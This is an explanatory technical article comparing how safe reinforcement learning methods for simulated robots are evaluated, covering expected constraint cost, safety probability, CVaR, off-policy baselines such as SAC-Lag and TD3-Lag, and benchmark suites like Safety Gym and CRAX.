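# Evaluating safe reinforcement learning against off-policy baselines: reward, constraint cost and the probability of safety

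## What is compared: reward, cost and safety

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the controller to keep some measure of harm low, such as collisions or time spent above a speed limit. Researchers develop these methods mostly on simulated robots and usually compare them in a table with one column for task performance and another for harm. Many methods in these tables are off-policy, meaning they learn from stored past experience. They need fewer trials than other methods but can be harder to keep within a safety limit.

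### A robot with a speed limit

HalfCheetah is a simulated robot that runs in a vertical plane on one front leg and one back leg, with six motorised joints. The *agent* is the learning program that controls it. At every step the agent receives an observation (the positions and velocities of the robot's parts) and outputs an action (six torques). The agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action, the simulator advances time by a twentieth of a second and returns a *reward*, which here is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort.

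One run of the task is an *episode*. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, the robot starts from a fixed posture with random noise added, and the episode stops after 1,000 steps. The noise makes each run of the same policy slightly different. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

So far nothing discourages the robot from running as fast as it can. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page describes a version of the task with a speed limit. A step incurs a *cost* of 1 if the robot moves faster than 3.2096 metres per second, and 0 otherwise. The episodic cost is therefore the number of steps on which the robot exceeded the limit, from 0 to 1,000. The limit is half the top speed that a standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), reached after a million steps of training.

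Descriptions of such tasks often mention MuJoCo, Gym and Gymnasium. MuJoCo is the physics engine, which computes how the robot moves when its motors push. Gym is OpenAI's programming interface between a learning program and a task. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) calls it the de facto standard in reinforcement learning research. Gymnasium is Gym's successor. The benchmark suite Safety-Gymnasium keeps the same interface but returns the cost at each step separately from the reward.

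Most learning algorithms also use a *discount factor*, written γ and often set to 0.99. They multiply a reward or cost that arrives k steps in the future by γ to the power k, so later ones count for less. A HalfCheetah that speeds on all 1,000 steps has an undiscounted cost of 1,000 but a discounted cost of only about 100. Discounted cost also depends on timing, so 25 fast steps cost about 22 at the start of an episode but about 0.001 at the end. A limit of 25 therefore means something different depending on whether costs are discounted. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, defines its constraint with discounting but reports undiscounted sums, so a reader has to check which one a paper's limit refers to.

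### The constrained problem

Subtracting the cost from the reward can make an unsafe policy optimal. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. The designer can instead fix the acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure adjust the fine until the car meets it.

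The formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function r, a cost function c and a cost limit d (plus γ, where the formulation uses discounting). Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the undiscounted form:

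$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, T is the last step of the episode, and 𝔼 denotes the average over all episodes that π could produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average episodic cost is at most d. With d = 25, HalfCheetah may exceed its speed limit on an average of 2.5% of steps and still count as a solution.

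Definitions of the cost constraint differ in whether they average over starting states. Ray and colleagues do, so low costs from most starting states can offset a high cost from another. Tomilin and colleagues define a stricter condition, that the expected cost must stay within the limit d from every starting state. In their experiments, however, they call a policy safe when its mean cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, which checks only the averaged condition.

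### Three results that do not determine one another

A comparison can report the average return, the average episodic cost, and the *safety probability*, which is the probability that an episode has no cost. The CMDP is defined using only the averages. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) writes return and cost as random variables, which their averages describe only partly.

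Two HalfCheetah policies can have the same average cost of 20 but very different safety probabilities. If one breaks the speed limit on exactly 20 steps of every episode, its safety probability is 0. If the other stays within the limit in 98% of episodes and speeds on all 1,000 steps of the rest, its safety probability is 98%. Both satisfy the cost limit d = 25. Because no episode can cost more than 1,000, an average cost of 20 is compatible with any safety probability from 0 to 98%. Safety probability doesn't determine average cost either. At 98%, the average cost can be anywhere from 0.02, if each unsafe episode has one speeding step, to 20, if each has 1,000.

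When cost counts unsafe steps, every unsafe episode has a cost of at least 1, so the probability of an unsafe episode cannot exceed the average cost. A true average of 0.01 therefore guarantees a safety probability of at least 99%. The bound gives no information for averages of 1 or more, which includes the usual limit of 25.

Return alone doesn't tell us a policy's cost or probability of safety either. A robot that never moves has a cost of 0, a safety probability of 1 and almost no return. At high returns, cost can still vary widely. The *Off-Policy Algorithms* page of OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning methods, lists two methods on a speed-limited humanoid whose returns differ by less than 1% (5,798 and 5,752), but whose average costs are 255 and 11, respectively.

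### On-policy and off-policy learning

An *on-policy* method collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates the policy from that batch, and then discards the batch because it came from the old policy. PPO is the best-known example. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used batches of 20,000 steps for its single-agent on-policy methods.

An *off-policy* method stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state from each step in a *replay buffer*. It learns from random samples of that buffer, most of which come from earlier versions of the policy. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses a buffer of a million steps and draws 256 at a time. One step can therefore be used in many updates, with an average of 16 in the off-policy runs of Tomilin and colleagues.

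A stored step shows only what happened next, whereas the quality of an action depends on everything that follows. Off-policy methods for robot control bridge the gap with a pair of components. The *critic* is a network that predicts the discounted sum of future rewards after action a in state s:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\, a_0=a\Big]$$

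A cost critic makes the same prediction with c in place of r. The *actor* is the policy network, which training pushes towards actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost. Suppose HalfCheetah is running just under its limit. A harder kick raises both predictions, so the actor's update has to trade reward against cost.

Reusing data reduces the number of steps needed for learning. Liu and colleagues gave several methods the same three million steps on a navigation task, in which a small robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Two on-policy methods, CPO and CUP, reached returns of 7.1 and 9.9, while SAC-Lag, an off-policy method, reached 20.6. All three had average costs between 18 and 22. The on-policy methods were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, so the result reflects how quickly each method learns per step, not its final performance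 or computing time. Tomilin and colleagues found that SAC, the algorithm underlying SAC-Lag, ran at 206,000 simulated steps per second, compared with 621,000 for PPO.

The drawback is that off-policy methods can have trouble staying within the cost limit, d. An on-policy method gathers data with the same policy it is training to meet the limit. An off-policy method can use a more exploratory policy to gather data, and Li and colleagues point out that nothing then automatically keeps the cost of data collection below d. They add that off-policy methods also struggle to meet the limit after training. However, when Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC-Lag for 500 million steps, far longer than most studies do, it ended within the limit on all four tasks they tried.

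### Two meanings of "off-policy baseline"

A baseline is an existing method that a new one has to beat, and the phrase "off-policy baseline" covers two quite different opponents.

SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) are unconstrained. They maximise return and ignore cost altogether. SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag are the same algorithms with a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. OmniSafe ran all four with a limit of 25, for one million steps on HalfCheetah and three million on the humanoid:

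| Method | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost | Humanoid return | Humanoid cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 11,489 | 982 | 6,040 | 41 |
| TD3 | 11,246 | 981 | 5,798 | 255 |
| SAC-Lag | 2,834 | 0 | 5,940 | 18 |
| TD3-Lag | 2,741 | 10 | 5,752 | 11 |

On HalfCheetah, SAC breaks the speed limit on 98% of steps and earns a return of 11,489, four times that of SAC-Lag. The gap reflects the speed limit rather than a weakness of SAC-Lag. The reward is essentially forward speed, so a robot that never exceeds 3.21 metres per second can collect at most about 3,210 in 1,000 steps, or slightly more if it uses its allowance of 25 steps above the limit. SAC-Lag gets 88% of that maximum.

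The unconstrained baseline shows how much the cost limit reduces the achievable return. On HalfCheetah the limit rules out most of the available return, while on the humanoid SAC-Lag gives up less than 2%. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained methods for a related reason, to show that their tasks were not "trivially" safe. On two of the easiest tasks in CRAX, however, unconstrained PPO finished within the cost limit, which leaves little for a safety comparison to measure. Unconstrained SAC did exceed the limit on one of those two, in which a humanoid walks under a low ceiling. The informative reference is therefore the unconstrained version of the same algorithm, and a PPO result is a poor substitute for it in an off-policy comparison.

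The most relevant baselines for a new safe method are SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and other constrained methods, because they address the same problem. A lower constraint cost than SAC's shows very little, because a robot that stays still would also achieve it. Liu and colleagues compare their method, which modifies SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, with those two and three other constrained off-policy methods.

### A policy, a method or a robot

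The statement "SAC-Lag keeps HalfCheetah under its speed limit" can be a claim about one trained policy, the training method, or a real robot, and each claim needs its own evidence.

To evaluate one trained policy, the tester freezes the network, runs it for many new episodes from random starts, and records the return and constraint cost of each. More episodes give a tighter confidence bound on how often that network fails.

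A claim about the method has to cover the policies that other training runs would produce. Training involves chance, and each *training seed*, the random number that starts a run, yields a different policy. These policies can differ drastically. The OmniSafe library reports an average cost of 0.00 for SAC-Lag on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 0.00. Liu and colleagues ran OmniSafe's SAC-Lag on the same task, with five seeds and 100 test episodes per seed, and got an average cost of 195.3 with a standard deviation of 389.3.

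The second pair of numbers probably comes from four policies that obeyed the limit and one that ignored it. If four never broke the limit and the fifth broke it on about 976 steps per episode, the average would be 195 and the standard deviation about 391. The average return of 3,322 also fits this explanation, because it is above the ceiling for a policy that never speeds. Running another thousand episodes with each policy would add almost no information about how often SAC-Lag goes wrong in this way, because the sample for that question is five policies, not 500 episodes.

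A claim about a physical robot needs evidence from outside the simulator. Ji and colleagues caution that results on their simulated tasks may not transfer to complex real-world applications. Friction, sensor delay and worn motors can make a real machine behave differently from its model. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that an agent can satisfy its constraint and still be unsafe if the cost function is badly designed. For example, staying within HalfCheetah's speed limit doesn't show that the robot is safe, because the limit is half of PPO's top speed and isn't based on any study of the speed at which such a robot would hurt someone or damage itself.

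## Choosing what counts as safe

The harm that the constraint cost represents determines which of two policies is safer, so researchers have to choose a safety criterion before choosing tasks or baselines.

### Two policies with the same average

Two policies for the speed-limited HalfCheetah can behave differently and still have the same average cost. Policy A breaks the limit on exactly 25 steps of every episode. Policy B obeys it in 97.5% of episodes and speeds on all 1,000 steps of the other 2.5%. If C is the undiscounted cost of one episode, then C is always 25 under A. Under B, C is 1,000 with probability 0.025 and otherwise 0, which also averages 25.

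| Criterion | Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 𝔼[C] | 25 | 25 |
| Within-limit probability, d = 25 | P(C ≤ 25) | 100% | 97.5% |
| Safety probability | P(C = 0) | 0% | 97.5% |
| Zero cost almost surely | P(C = 0) = 1 | fails | fails |
| Mean of the worst 5% (CVaR) | CVaR₀.₀₅(C) | 25 | 500 |

The expected-cost criterion, 𝔼[C] ≤ d, can't distinguish A from B. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely adopted formulation in safe reinforcement learning, and there is a mathematical reason for its popularity. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, expected cost has the same structure as expected return. If both use the same discount factor, the value of the combined signal r + λc is the value of r plus λ times the value of c, so a method can handle cost with the same techniques it uses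 for reward. The drawback is that the criterion depends only on mean cost. A Lagrange multiplier responds to the gap between mean cost and d, and Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that two policies with equal means produce the same gap. Training would therefore penalize A and B equally.

### Probabilities instead of averages

A within-limit constraint caps the fraction of episodes that cost too much:

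$$P(C \le d) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here δ is the largest acceptable fraction, for example 0.05. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) study the discounted version and explain why it is harder to learn. Expected cost is a sum with one term per step, but whether the total stays below d depends on the whole episode. A robot that has used 24 units of its 25-unit budget should behave differently from one in the same position that has used none. Lu and Yi therefore give the policy the remaining budget as well as the current state.

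A constraint on safety probability is stricter, because it tolerates no cost at all in a safe episode:

$$P(C = 0) \ge 1-\delta$$

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) defines a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state stays inside a safe set at every step of the episode. Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. This matters in long episodes, where small risks at each step accumulate. If each of 1,000 steps carried an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, only about 37% of episodes would be free of violations.

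Setting δ to 0 gives an *almost sure* constraint, one that holds with probability 1. It has two versions with easily confused names. The first requires P(C = 0) = 1, and the second requires P(C ≤ d) = 1. *Saute RL* (2022) addresses the second and describes it as much stronger than constraints on the average or on CVaR. With d = 25, policy A satisfies the second version even though it breaks the speed limit in every episode. Readers therefore need to know the limit d to interpret a claim that a method is "almost surely safe".

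Even so, an almost-sure limit rules out many policies that a limit on the average permits. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy moves left exactly five times and then goes right. Under an expected limit of 5, the optimal policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time, so damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes.

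### The worst cases

The within-limit probability counts bad episodes without measuring how bad they are. Policy B would score the same 97.5% if its bad episodes cost 26 instead of 1,000. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, measures severity: it is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

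where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. For policy B and α = 0.05, half of the worst 5% of episodes cost 1,000 and the other half cost 0, so the result is 500.

A popular shortcut is to average all the costs at or above the 95th percentile. It works for continuous distributions but fails badly here. B's 95th percentile is 0, and every episode costs at least 0, so the shortcut returns the overall mean of 25 and the bad episodes vanish from the result. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use a form that also handles such lumpy costs. With α again standing for the worst fraction, it reads:

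$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta,0)]}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

For policy B the minimum lies at η = 0 and equals 25/0.05 = 500. (Hou and colleagues themselves write α for the confidence level, so their 0.95 is the 0.05 used here. Papers differ on this, and a reader has to check.)

If costs are never negative, setting η = 0 in the formula also shows that CVaR cannot exceed the mean cost divided by α. A limit of 25 on the mean cost therefore allows the worst 10% of episodes to average as much as 250 and the worst 5% as much as 500, and Policy B reaches both maximums.

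Real policies come close to them too. Tetteh and Fleming ran the final policies of five standard methods for 100 episodes on each of three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, then estimated CVaR by averaging the costs of the ten costliest episodes. The results ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25. Most of these policies also had mean costs above the limit, between 47 and 87, so CVaR wasn't needed to reject them. But on a goal-navigation task, CPO met the limit with a mean cost of 19, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for about 73% of its total cost. That result comes from three training runs, and CPO's return was only 2.9, against about 25 for the best methods.

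Requiring a low CVaR isn't always realistic. On the same navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including cost critics trained on CVaR, but return collapsed before CVaR over the worst tenth came close to 25. On the two locomotion tasks with the worst tails, several SAC variants brought CVaR below 25 while keeping their return, as did ordinary Lagrangian methods trained with a lower limit on mean cost.

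### What a cost limit guarantees

Markov's inequality gives the exact price of relying on an average. If C is never negative, then for any positive a,

$$P(C\ge a)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}$$

The reason is that episodes costing at least a contribute at least a × P(C ≥ a) to the mean, and the other episodes can't subtract anything. Setting a = 1 recovers the earlier bound for whole-number costs:

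$$P(\text{any violation})\le \mathbb{E}[C]$$

Wachi and colleagues derive the same bound differently. The probability that at least one step is unsafe is no greater than the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps.

At the usual limit of 25, this bound permits a violation in every episode, as policy A demonstrates. The limit also doesn't guarantee that most episodes stay within it. A cost above 25 is at least 26, and the inequality caps the probability of that at 25/26, or 96%. A policy with a cost of 26 in 25 out of 26 episodes, and zero in the other, has a mean cost of exactly 25 but stays within the limit in only 4% of episodes. The guarantee becomes useful only for much larger costs. At most a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can have a cost of 1,000 or more.

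Two common design choices weaken the bound further. First, some tasks use fractional costs. In the CRAX benchmark, for example, a robot that rises above a height threshold incurs a cost that grows with the excess. A violation can therefore add almost nothing to the total, and violations can be frequent even when the mean cost is tiny. Second, discounting gives late violations almost no weight. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the discounted mean cost would have to be below roughly 0.0000004 to guarantee a safety probability of 99%.

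In theorems about safe learning, too, "with high probability" may refer to something other than episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy it selects for execution keeps its expected cost within d. The paper states that this doesn't guarantee that every trajectory has a cost of at most d. Policies A and B would both satisfy the theorem's limit on expected cost at d = 25.

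### Recovering a probability from a cumulative limit

Markov's inequality also works in the other direction: a sufficiently small cumulative limit enforces a safety probability. Chen and colleagues write the constraint as a requirement on the average fraction of safe steps in an episode that runs from step 0 to step T:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}(s_t\ \text{is safe})\Big]\ge 1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$$

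The symbol **1** equals 1 when the state is safe and 0 when it isn't. Multiplying the requirement through by T + 1, the number of steps, limits the expected number of unsafe steps to at most δ. By the bound above, the probability of at least one unsafe step is then also at most δ. Someone who wants a safety probability of 97.5% can therefore use an existing method that constrains expected cost and set its limit to 0.025 instead of 25. The guarantee applies only if the trained policy meets that limit.

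The price is that the new limit rejects many policies that are safe enough. Policy B already has a safety probability of 97.5%, yet its expected cost is 1,000 times too high. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a cumulative constraint can imply a probabilistic one without being equivalent to it. Chen and colleagues bound what the substitution costs in return. If P* is the best return under the probabilistic constraint and P̂* the best under the cumulative one, then

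$$\hat P^\star \le P^\star \le \hat P^\star+\hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

Here λ̂* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the cumulative problem, which measures how much its constraint limits return. The result assumes that the policy network can represent any policy. For long episodes, the loss is at most about λ̂*δ, which is small if the constraint is easy to satisfy. If the constraint is hard to satisfy, λ̂* can be large, making the bound uninformative. At δ = 0 the two problems coincide because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in practically every episode.

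### When a permitted failure becomes a target

Constraining the safety probability directly has its own weakness, because one violation makes an episode unsafe and further violations don't change that. A HalfCheetah that has already broken its speed limit can sprint to the end and earn more reward without making the episode count as any less safe. The constraint therefore encourages policies like Policy B.

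Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, show the effect with a choice between two actions. The first uses no energy and always ends in an unsafe state. The second uses one unit of energy and ends safely half the time. If the required safety probability is 25%, the policy that uses the least energy picks the first action half the time. Its safety probability is then exactly 25%, although always choosing the second action would give 50%.

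Schmid and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%. The standard controller saved energy by occasionally "giving up" on the delivery. They removed the incentive to do this by counting only the energy used on safe trips, since the battery charge left in a crashed quadcopter doesn't matter. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average energy used on successful trips fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

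Whether the standard behaviour is a fault depends on the application. In Schmid and colleagues' examples, it is reasonable to let an office warm up to 26 °C in summer, trading some discomfort for a lower bill, but not for an airline to accept a crash to save fuel.

### An experiment with a limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) centred their comparison in *SB-TRPO* on safety probability. Theirs is an on-policy trust-region method, which limits how far a single update can change the policy. CPO, another trust-region method, searches the nearby policies that meet the cost limit for the one with the highest reward. If it finds none that meet the limit, it uses the entire update to reduce cost. With a limit of zero, this can happen for much of training, and CPO often ends up with a policy that is safe because it does very little.

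SB-TRPO asks for less. If c*ₖ is the lowest expected cost within reach of the current policy πₖ, the next policy has to satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^\star\big)$$

where J_c is expected discounted cost. With β = 0.75, the value used on every task, each update must achieve three quarters of the available cost reduction and can use its remaining freedom to raise reward. In practice the algorithm computes the step that best increases reward and the step that best decreases cost, then mixes in just enough of the second to meet the requirement. Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal version converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest return available at that cost, in problems with finitely many states and actions. The neural-network version approximates this and has no such guarantee.

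They trained SB-TRPO and ten baselines on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 20 million steps and with five seeds each. All the baselines had a cost limit of 0, and none was off-policy, so the results don't rank SAC-Lag or TD3-Lag. Besides mean return and cost, the tables report two figures computed from N episodes with returns Rᵢ and costs Cᵢ:

$$\text{safety probability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[C_i=0],\qquad \text{safe reward}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i=0]$$

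Safe reward is thus the average return after every episode with a violation has had its return replaced by 0. A selection of the results, averaged over seeds:

| Task | Method | Return | Cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | SB-TRPO | 860 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 860 |
| Hopper Velocity | PPO-Lag | 890 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 510 |
| Hopper Velocity | CUP | 1,400 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1,000 |
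| Swimmer Velocity | SB-TRPO | 49 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Swimmer Velocity | CUP | 38 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 34 |
| Swimmer Velocity | P3O | 110 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 94 |
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| Point Goal | CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | −1.3 |

PPO-Lag on the one-legged Hopper has a mean cost of 2.9, which would easily satisfy a limit of 25, yet 42% of its episodes contain a violation. The standard deviation of its safety probability across only five seeds is 0.44, which suggests that some runs produced policies that nearly always obeyed the speed limit and others produced ones that rarely did.

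On Swimmer Velocity, the two safety measures rank the methods differently. CUP and P3O have a lower mean cost than SB-TRPO, but they break the limit in 10% and 12% of episodes, compared with 2% for SB-TRPO. SB-TRPO's rare violations are evidently much longer. The choice between CUP and SB-TRPO on safety alone therefore depends on whether one long violation is worse than several short ones.

Safe reward combines task performance and safety in one number, with a fixed trade-off between them. On Hopper, CUP scores 1,000 and SB-TRPO scores 860, even though 28% of CUP's episodes are unsafe. Those episodes count as zero, but CUP's return is high enough to make up for them.

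Safe reward, which counts unsafe episodes as 0, is also misleading when returns are negative. This can happen in navigation tasks, where a robot loses reward by moving away from its goal. Replacing a negative return with 0 raises the average, so a violation improves the score. A policy that earns −10 in every episode has a safe reward of −10 if all its episodes are safe, but 0 if they are all unsafe. In the published results, CPO's average on Point Goal rises from −1.5 to −1.3 once its unsafe episodes count as 0. Wagner and colleagues limit the problem in their own tables by marking negative values in red and picking the highest safe reward only from methods with a safety probability of at least 50%. Someone who reuses the metric to rank methods automatically would lose that protection. A simple fix is to score unsafe episodes at or below the worst return the task allows.

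### When a positive limit is the right one

Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits for what they call soft constraints, such as wear and resource use. Wear is the clearest case because it accumulates from one episode to the next. After 10,000 episodes, the total is about 10,000 times the mean, even if some episodes contributed much more than others. Policies A and B would therefore wear out a motor at the same rate, and expected cost measures the wear its owner has to pay for.

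An average fits the other example, a robot that has to finish its mission before the battery runs out, less well because charge left over from one mission doesn't make up for running out on another. If the battery holds 25 units, policy A always gets home and policy B fails on one mission in 40, so the two policies differ in within-limit probability.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit on collisions with people misstates the aim, since no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. They add that in practice the limit becomes a setting to tune. Methods needed a violation level of about 17 to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the velocity tasks, and these numbers are unrelated to how much harm is tolerable.

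To test the effect of a positive limit, Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the baselines with a limit of 15. On Swimmer Velocity, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001, so it broke the speed limit in almost every episode, much as policy A does. They conclude that on the easier tasks the looser limit reduced safety without substantially improving reward. This conclusion is too strong for Car Circle, where a wheeled robot drives in circles inside a boundary. CPO's safe reward there rose from 0.96 to 8.3 while its safety probability dropped from 0.99 to 0.54. The safe reward of C-TRPO, a close relative of CPO, rose from 0.54 to 11. Two other baselines did worse on both measures. A positive limit can therefore improve performance a great deal, though a designer may or may not accept the accompanying loss of safety.

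A limit of zero also has practical problems. Because cost can't fall below zero, a Lagrange multiplier can only go up, and Wagner and colleagues report that results become very sensitive to its starting value. This puts PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag at a disadvantage in their comparison, because these methods weren't designed for a limit of zero. The zero limit didn't eliminate violations either. On the harder navigation tasks, SB-TRPO's safety probability was between 0.66 and 0.79, and Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards at deployment.

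The criterion used to evaluate a policy can differ from the limit used to train it. A researcher can train SAC-Lag with whatever positive limit makes learning stable, then use new test episodes to estimate the finished policy's safety probability. If a single violation would destroy the machine, that probability is the right measure for comparing methods, even if all of them were trained with a limit on mean constraint cost.

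## Choosing tasks and cost limits

The task determines how much there is to measure in each episode under a given safety criterion. So two research groups can use the same criterion and rank the same methods differently because they chose different tasks.

### The parts of a task

A benchmark task consists of a robot, a reward, a cost, a cost limit, an episode length and a rule for ending episodes early. Each of these can change which method looks best.

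Ray and colleagues trained the same methods on three robots, and their results show the effect of the robot most clearly. Point turns and slides on a flat surface with two controls, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. PPO-Lag, which is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, earned 35% of unconstrained PPO's return on the Point tasks, 37% on the Car tasks and 0% on the Doggo tasks. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with Doggo, but PPO-Lag couldn't learn to walk while keeping costs down. A Doggo score therefore mixes the difficulty of learning to move with the difficulty of limiting costs, which a Point score keeps separate.

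Rewards often include a bonus for staying upright. In Humanoid Height, a CRAX task in which a humanoid walks under a low ceiling, each step earns the forward speed plus a bonus of 1, minus a small penalty for effort. A humanoid that stood still for all 1,000 steps would earn nearly 1,000. At the middle difficulty level, two of the constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues trained earned 1,087 and 1,244, so these scores are little evidence that the humanoid walked.

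The limit of 25 is arbitrary. Ray and colleagues used it in their Safety Gym experiments, where every episode had 1,000 steps, and later researchers kept it. Safety Gym supplies a cost at each step but no limit, because Ray and colleagues regard the limit as the human designer's decision. Tomilin and colleagues apply 25 to episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, this allows a robot arm to be unsafe for 12.5% of a 200-step episode, but a humanoid for only 1.25% of a 2,000-step episode. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to 0 on every task.

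Early termination can make a bad policy look safe. In CRAX, an episode ends when a humanoid's torso leaves a set range of heights, usually because it has fallen, and it then collects no more reward or cost. HalfCheetah's episodes always run to the end. On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, the on-policy method FOCOPS had a lower average cost than PPO-Lag (3.1 versus 12.0), but also a much lower return (228 versus 2,443). The FOCOPS humanoid barely ran, and it may have fallen within seconds. Reporting average episode length next to cost would show whether it did. Another remedy is to add a cost for falling, as CRAX does in Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards.

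### Speed limits and scattered hazards

Most of the robot tasks in these comparisons involve either a speed limit or an arena with hazards.

In a velocity task, reward and cost both depend on speed, so the best policy is simply to run just below the speed limit and exceed it for the 25 steps permitted. Episodes differ only by slight noise in the robot's starting posture, and the robot doesn't need to detect its surroundings.

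Navigation tasks are less predictable. In Point Goal, the hazards are circles on the floor, and Safety Gym rearranges them at random before each episode, so a policy can't memorise a safe route and has to react to simulated lidar, which reports the direction and distance of nearby objects. The cost of an episode therefore depends on the layout as well as the policy. Unlike HalfCheetah, Point Goal has no simple formula for the best return within the cost limit, so researchers can only compare methods with one another.

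The velocity and navigation tasks produce very different results. Ji and colleagues trained eight constrained on-policy methods on six velocity tasks and 20 navigation tasks at the easier of two constrained levels. The average cost ended above 25 in 4 of the 48 velocity results and 87 of the 160 navigation results. They write that every method met the limit on the velocity tasks, but TRPO-Lag's cost on the humanoid is 60 in their table. Each average comes from only ten rounds of evaluation, so some of the results just above 25 could be due to chance, but chance does not explain large excesses such as CUP's cost of 137 on a button-pressing task.

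A method that does well only on velocity tasks has shown that it can hold a speed, which is little evidence that it can avoid obstacles it has never seen. Obstacle density also matters, so a claim that a method "solves" the Car Goal task means little without the level. Level 2 has more hazards than Level 1. When Ji and colleagues moved the Car robot from Level 1 to Level 2, unconstrained PPO's return hardly changed (32.6 to 31.6), but its cost rose from 59 to 216. TRPO-Lag's return fell from 27.5 to 3.3, and its cost still rose from 27 to 47.

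### From Safety Gym to CRAX

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. It combines the three robots with three tasks: reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each combination has two levels with hazards, which makes 18 constrained environments. Each also has one level without hazards, for checking that a method can learn the task. Besides the circles on the floor, the robot may have to avoid fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

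Researchers then extended this range with safe-control-gym (2021), which covers simpler machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart and small quadrotors. The thesis *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* explains that it includes methods from control theory as well as reinforcement learning. The suite also lets the user disturb the robot's inputs or change its mass, which few of the other suites emphasise. Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) uses the PyBullet physics engine instead of MuJoCo. In one of its tasks, a ball or a car has to circle as fast as possible without leaving a marked area.

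In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) objected that safe-control-gym's machines were too simple and that Bullet-Safety-Gym had too few types of robot. Their suite adds drones, robot arms and tasks such as chasing a target. It has seven types of task and eight types of constraint, which can be combined. All its algorithms build on TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and use the same network size. This isolates the effect of each safety mechanism, but because TRPO is on-policy, GUARD has no off-policy baseline.

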